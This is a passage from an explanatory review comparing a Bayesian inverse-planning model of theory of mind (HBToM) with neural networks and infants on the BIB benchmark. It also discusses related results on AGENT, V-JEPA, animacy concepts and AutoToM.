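However, the advantage is probably small. The synthetic data determined only four numbers, which do not affect the preferences and efficiency that the model infers. If two outcomes differ in only one surprise score, the coefficients cannot change which outcome ranks higher, as long as more surprise lowers the rating. They matter when one outcome is more surprising on one score and less surprising on another. For instance, suppose one agent reaches its usual object by a very inefficient route, with a goal surprise of 0.1 and an efficiency surprise of 0.9, while another goes straight to the other object, with a goal surprise of 0.9 and an efficiency surprise of 0.1. Leaving likelihood aside, the published coefficients give the inefficient route a plausibility of 0.07 and the change of object 0.009. Other coefficients could reverse this order, but most BIB pairs vary either the goal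 or the efficiency of the path, so such conflicts should be uncommon.

The networks' measure also depended partly on the test. Gandhi and colleagues chose the worst step because it gave higher scores, and those scores can't be calculated without unexpected outcomes, which the background episodes lack. Bortoletto and colleagues also used the worst step for their main results and reported the average separately.

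One could score HBToM in nearly the same way, using the probability of the agent's least likely step and no classifiers. This would answer the objection about expectedness and leave only the one about built-in assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not report results from this scoring method.

### The missing ablations

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues planned ablations to test each surprise score without the others, and predicted that none would be sufficient alone. Goal surprise fails when there is only one goal, and efficiency surprise fails when an agent moves efficiently to an unexpected object. They thought likelihood surprise was more promising, but doubted that it could cover every way people find behavior surprising.

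Likelihood surprise alone might still be enough for much of BIB. Suppose A and B lie in opposite directions in an open grid and β is 0.8. For the agent that has always chosen A, the model gives a first step toward A a probability of about 0.30 and one toward B about 0.09. For a newcomer, each has a probability of about 0.19. Likelihood surprise would therefore rank these steps in the order BIB requires. It would be less reliable when the objects lie in similar directions, because the first steps would give little evidence of the goal and an unrelated clumsy step could determine the score.

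No later version of the paper with these ablations seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) still cites the 2022 workshop version, and the abstract of Zhi-Xuan's 2025 thesis describes other systems. The published accuracy figures therefore apply only to the three scores used together.

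## How the model compares with neural networks and infants

HBToM scored higher than earlier and later neural networks on most of BIB's tasks. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent (chance is 50). Gandhi and colleagues published BC-MLP, BC-RNN and Video-RNN as baselines with the benchmark. The video transformer comes from *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2023). Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare the IRENE network with HBToM.

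| Task | HBToM | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7 | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Multi-agent | 99.2 | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Irrational agent | 96.6 | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
| Blocking barrier | 99.7 | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 |

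Several networks outscored HBToM on the simpler efficiency pairs. On path control, HBToM scored 94.9%, behind Video-RNN (99.2%), IRENE (98.1%) and the video transformer (97.5%). On time control, all five networks beat its 97.2%. These pairs require little more than expecting agents to take short routes, and the networks could learn that from thousands of training episodes. Converting movement to grid steps may have lowered HBToM's scores by a few points.

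The network scores date from 2021 to 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. The video transformer has about 770,000 adjustable parameters and the two BC networks have just under a million each, so all three are tiny by current standards.

### How the networks work and where they fail

All five networks process the eight familiarization trials, then predict what happens next in the test trial. A large prediction error counts as surprise. The three baselines follow the design of ToMnet, a 2018 network that condenses an agent's past behavior into a short list of numbers. BC stands for behavior cloning, which means learning to predict the agent's next action from examples. BC-MLP processes moments from the familiarization trials separately, while BC-RNN processes them in order. Video-RNN also processes them in order, but predicts the whole next video frame.

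On the preference task, BC-RNN and Video-RNN predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which object it had chosen before. Because the benchmark balances the distances, this shortcut gives a score of about 50%. BC-MLP scored far below 50% because it had learned where the agent's goal was instead of which object it was.

The networks' training data included evidence against both mistakes. In 10,000 of the background episodes, an agent consistently chooses one of two objects while their positions vary. However, those objects are always right next to the agent, and Gandhi and colleagues suspect that the recurrent networks (the two with RNN in their names) could not generalize to longer trips. When Stojnić and colleagues trained the networks again, BC-RNN's error on these episodes was about ten times that of BC-MLP, so BC-RNN may not have learned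 the preferences well in the first place.

The baselines used another shortcut on the instrumental task, predicting that the agent would go straight to the object. With it, they scored 98.8% to 99.7% without a barrier, but only 47.1% to 62.9% when a barrier blocked the object. In the background episodes, the green barrier encloses the agent and never the object.

The video transformer also works from pixels. To save computation, it keeps only the three patches of each frame that changed most since the previous frame. It then predicts the agent's next position using attention, which weighs how relevant each patch is to the others. It scored 80.8% on the preference task, well above the baselines, but Hein and Diepold found that it too relied on quirks of the training data. In 47% of instrumental trials, it gave some probability to the agent reaching the key on its first step, although the key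 was usually far away, because the key is always next to the agent in the background episodes.

The video transformer scored only 34.1% on the irrational-agent pairs because its prediction error was usually slightly larger for the agent that had been inefficient from the start. Hein and Diepold attribute this to the background episodes, which contain no inefficient agents. The network's early layers responded differently to the two agents, but the difference almost disappeared in later layers.

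IRENE represents each frame as a graph. Every agent, object and barrier is a node with a type, color, shape and position, and the links between nodes represent spatial relations such as "next to". A transformer summarizes the familiarization trials, and the network predicts where the agent will go next. IRENE scored highest of the networks on multi-agent, irrational-agent and blocking-barrier pairs, but only 78.4% when there was no barrier and 52.4% when the barrier was not in the way. Bortoletto and colleagues argue that the older networks did well on these last two kinds of pair only because their shortcut happened to work. But an observer that understood barriers would pass both of these as well as the blocking-barrier pairs. IRENE may have linked the presence of a green barrier to the key regardless of whether the barrier blocked the object.

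### What each method started with

The networks learned from BIB's 28,000 background episodes, all with expected outcomes. These consist of 10,000 preference episodes, 10,000 in which an agent travels to a single object, 4,000 in which a second agent replaces the first, and 4,000 with a green barrier. The baselines and the video transformer trained on 22,400 of them (80%). None of these episodes matches an evaluation task exactly, so the networks had to combine what they had learned from different types of episode.

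HBToM used none of the background episodes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead gave it hand-written rules, a planner, the assumption that goals are objects, and the 220 synthetic tuning episodes. The model read the position of everything in the scene from data files that accompany the videos. Before running it, the researchers smoothed zigzag paths into diagonals and removed the frames in which an unlocked barrier fades away.

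Hein and Diepold caution that HBToM requires these symbolic states and that its designers engineered it specifically for tasks like BIB's. Both points are correct and matter for any comparison with a network that works from pixels. Comparing HBToM with IRENE helps separate the effects of symbolic input and task-specific design, because IRENE also reads scene descriptions from the data files but has no built-in planner or assumption about goals. IRENE scored 48.5% on the preference task, 51 points below HBToM, so symbolic input alone does not explain the gap.

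IRENE's score on the preference task stayed low when Bortoletto and colleagues varied the network and its training. Four altered versions scored between 48.2% and 50.7%, and training IRENE on 14 other combinations of the background tasks never changed its score by more than two points. The video transformer, by contrast, scored 80.8% without any symbolic input.

The assumption that goals are objects probably explains more of the gap, since the familiarization trials of the preference task do little to show whether the agent is after the object or its location. In the multi-agent task, where location is not a competing explanation, IRENE reached 74.9% (79.4% in a second table of the same paper). But IRENE is one network, and another design or training method might make better use of the same scene descriptions.

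A program that extracts the symbolic states from images could remove the need for the data files. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a version of HBToM adapted to convert 3D observations into symbolic states performed similarly on the 3D form of BIB used in DARPA's program, but they give no figures. Figures would be useful because 3D scenes can be much harder. On the 3D videos that Gandhi and colleagues made, Video-RNN's score fell from 99.2% to 66.3% on path control and from 99.9% to 75.4% on time control.

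### Three senses of data efficiency

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe HBToM as capable of few-shot learning, meaning that it can learn about a new agent from a few observations. At test, every method sees the same eight familiarization trials, but HBToM draws the expected conclusions from them far more reliably. Some methods may need fewer than eight trials, since the video transformer did almost as well on the preference task with one trial as with all eight.

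Data efficiency can also mean needing few training episodes, and by this measure HBToM is far ahead. It used 220 episodes for tuning, while the baselines and the video transformer used 22,400. More background episodes of the same kind might not have helped the networks much. When Bortoletto and colleagues trained IRENE without the 4,000 barrier episodes, its average over the five task sets stayed at about 75%. Its instrumental score rose from 71.5% to 80.4%, while its score on the inaccessible-goal task fell by about eight points.

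The third sense is needing little human engineering. HBToM does worse than the networks here because its designers wrote the rules of the grid world by hand. Hein and Diepold also chose some features of their network with BIB in mind, such as an additional prediction task that improved its preference score, but the network had to learn from examples what keys and barriers do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this work the main drawback of structured models, and expect it to grow as environments become more realistic and goals more complex. But they say such models are accurate in the environments they were designed for, often with little or no training. They also value the explanations these models offer. When a trial is implausible under HBToM, a researcher can check whether the agent's goal or its efficiency is the reason, which a neural network's prediction error does not show.

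Gandhi and colleagues point out that infants probably need only eight clips of this kind, while networks need thousands. But they add that infants may bring inborn knowledge as well as months of experience with people and objects. The background episodes and HBToM's rules substitute for that earlier knowledge in different ways.

### A similar result on AGENT

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar et al., 2021) compared a Bayesian model with a neural network on a related benchmark. The benchmark's 3D animations test expectations about object preferences, efficient movement, hidden obstacles, and how much effort an agent will make to get an object. Tenenbaum and Gutfreund coauthored both this paper and the HBToM paper, so the two results do not come from independent groups.

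The Bayesian model, BIPaCK, rebuilds each scene in a physics simulator and plans a path for the agent. Its surprise score is the average distance between the paths it predicts and the path the agent takes. The neural network, ToMnet-G, extends ToMnet with a graph of the scene. In the main comparison, Shu and colleagues gave both models the true positions of everything in the scene.

When training covered every type of trial, BIPaCK scored 96% and ToMnet-G 90%, close to the 91% of a single human observer. The gap widened when training left out some of the tested trial types. With one type missing from a scenario, BIPaCK scored 94% and ToMnet-G 65%. With an entire scenario missing, they scored 94% and 71%.

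ToMnet-G's errors resemble those on BIB. In some preference trials, the agent always moves away from the object behind the harder obstacle, and ToMnet-G relied on this cue instead of the agent's earlier choices. When trained without the trials in which an agent passes through a wall, it scored 5% on them, nearly always rating the impossible path as less surprising than the possible one. BIPaCK scored 100% on these trials. Its weakest results, 75% to 80%, came from trials with low walls, where it overestimated the effort of jumping and predicted that the agent would walk around.

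BIPaCK's result strengthens the case for inverse planning because it avoids the objection that HBToM benefited from classifiers trained on implausible examples. BIPaCK's surprise score is similar to a network's prediction error, and its training trials contained only expected outcomes. However, BIPaCK also depends on built-in knowledge of physics and an accurate reconstruction of the scene, which Shu and colleagues note may not be possible for real scenes. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on AGENT too, but they could find no model code and had great difficulty reproducing the method from the paper alone.

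### Comparison with infants

HBToM's high accuracy reflects agreement with the benchmark's answers more than with infants' behavior. It scored above 98% on the multi-agent, inaccessible-goal and instrumental tasks, where 11-month-olds showed no detectable effect, and 96.6% on the irrational-agent pairs, although infants did not clearly separate efficient from inefficient agents. Its scores agree with the infant results only on the preference task and the ordinary efficiency task. Stojnić and colleagues converted the baselines' surprise scores and infants' looking times to a common scale. On average, the baselines differed from infants by 0.297 to 0.492, while an imaginary observer equally surprised by everything differed by only 0.143. HBToM would probably also differ from infants more than this observer does, because it separates the two outcomes sharply on every task.

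### Later methods

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of a current video or multimodal model on BIB. Results from related tasks give some idea of what learned models can do, but they do not show how such a model would score on BIB.

The clearest example comes from intuitive physics, which concerns how objects behave rather than what agents want. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas et al., 2025) tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by filling in missing parts of videos. The network picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, without hand-coded concepts or training on the benchmark. Versions trained on a single week of video still scored above chance. The two multimodal language models in the study, both from 2024, scored close to chance. V-JEPA scored lower on two other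 physics benchmarks, at 66% and 62%.

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, gave a network a single concept, animacy. In their task, based on Woodward's reaching study, a person or animal follows an object to its new place, while an inanimate thing such as a suitcase returns to the old location. One version of the network received a label marking each actor as animate or inanimate, with no explanation of what the label meant. With 320 training examples, this version reached 100% accuracy, while the version without labels reached about 80%, or 87% with four times as many examples. On actors that had not appeared in training, the labeled version scored 100% and the unlabeled version 65%. Some improvement is expected because the correct answers depend on animacy, but the size of the improvement shows that one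 suitable concept can replace many training examples.

Other researchers use language models to reduce the engineering that inverse planning requires. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2025) uses a language model to choose which mental states to include, propose possible values for them and estimate the probabilities. If the answer remains too uncertain, the method adds another mental state or an earlier moment of the story. In one example, a florist arranges roses without knowing that a monkey has damaged them, and the question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first model left out her actions and gave a probability of 0.50, so the method added them and her goal.

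AutoToM averaged 80.9% on five theory-of-mind benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the 2024 language model it was built on. When Zhang and colleagues specified the structure of the models by hand, the average was 82.7%, so automating this step lowered the average by less than two points. BIB was not among the five benchmarks, and AutoToM received even the video-based questions as text. To apply it to BIB, someone would have to describe the animations in words or connect the method to a planner. AutoToM saves engineering only because it uses a language model trained on vast amounts of text, far more data than HBToM needs.
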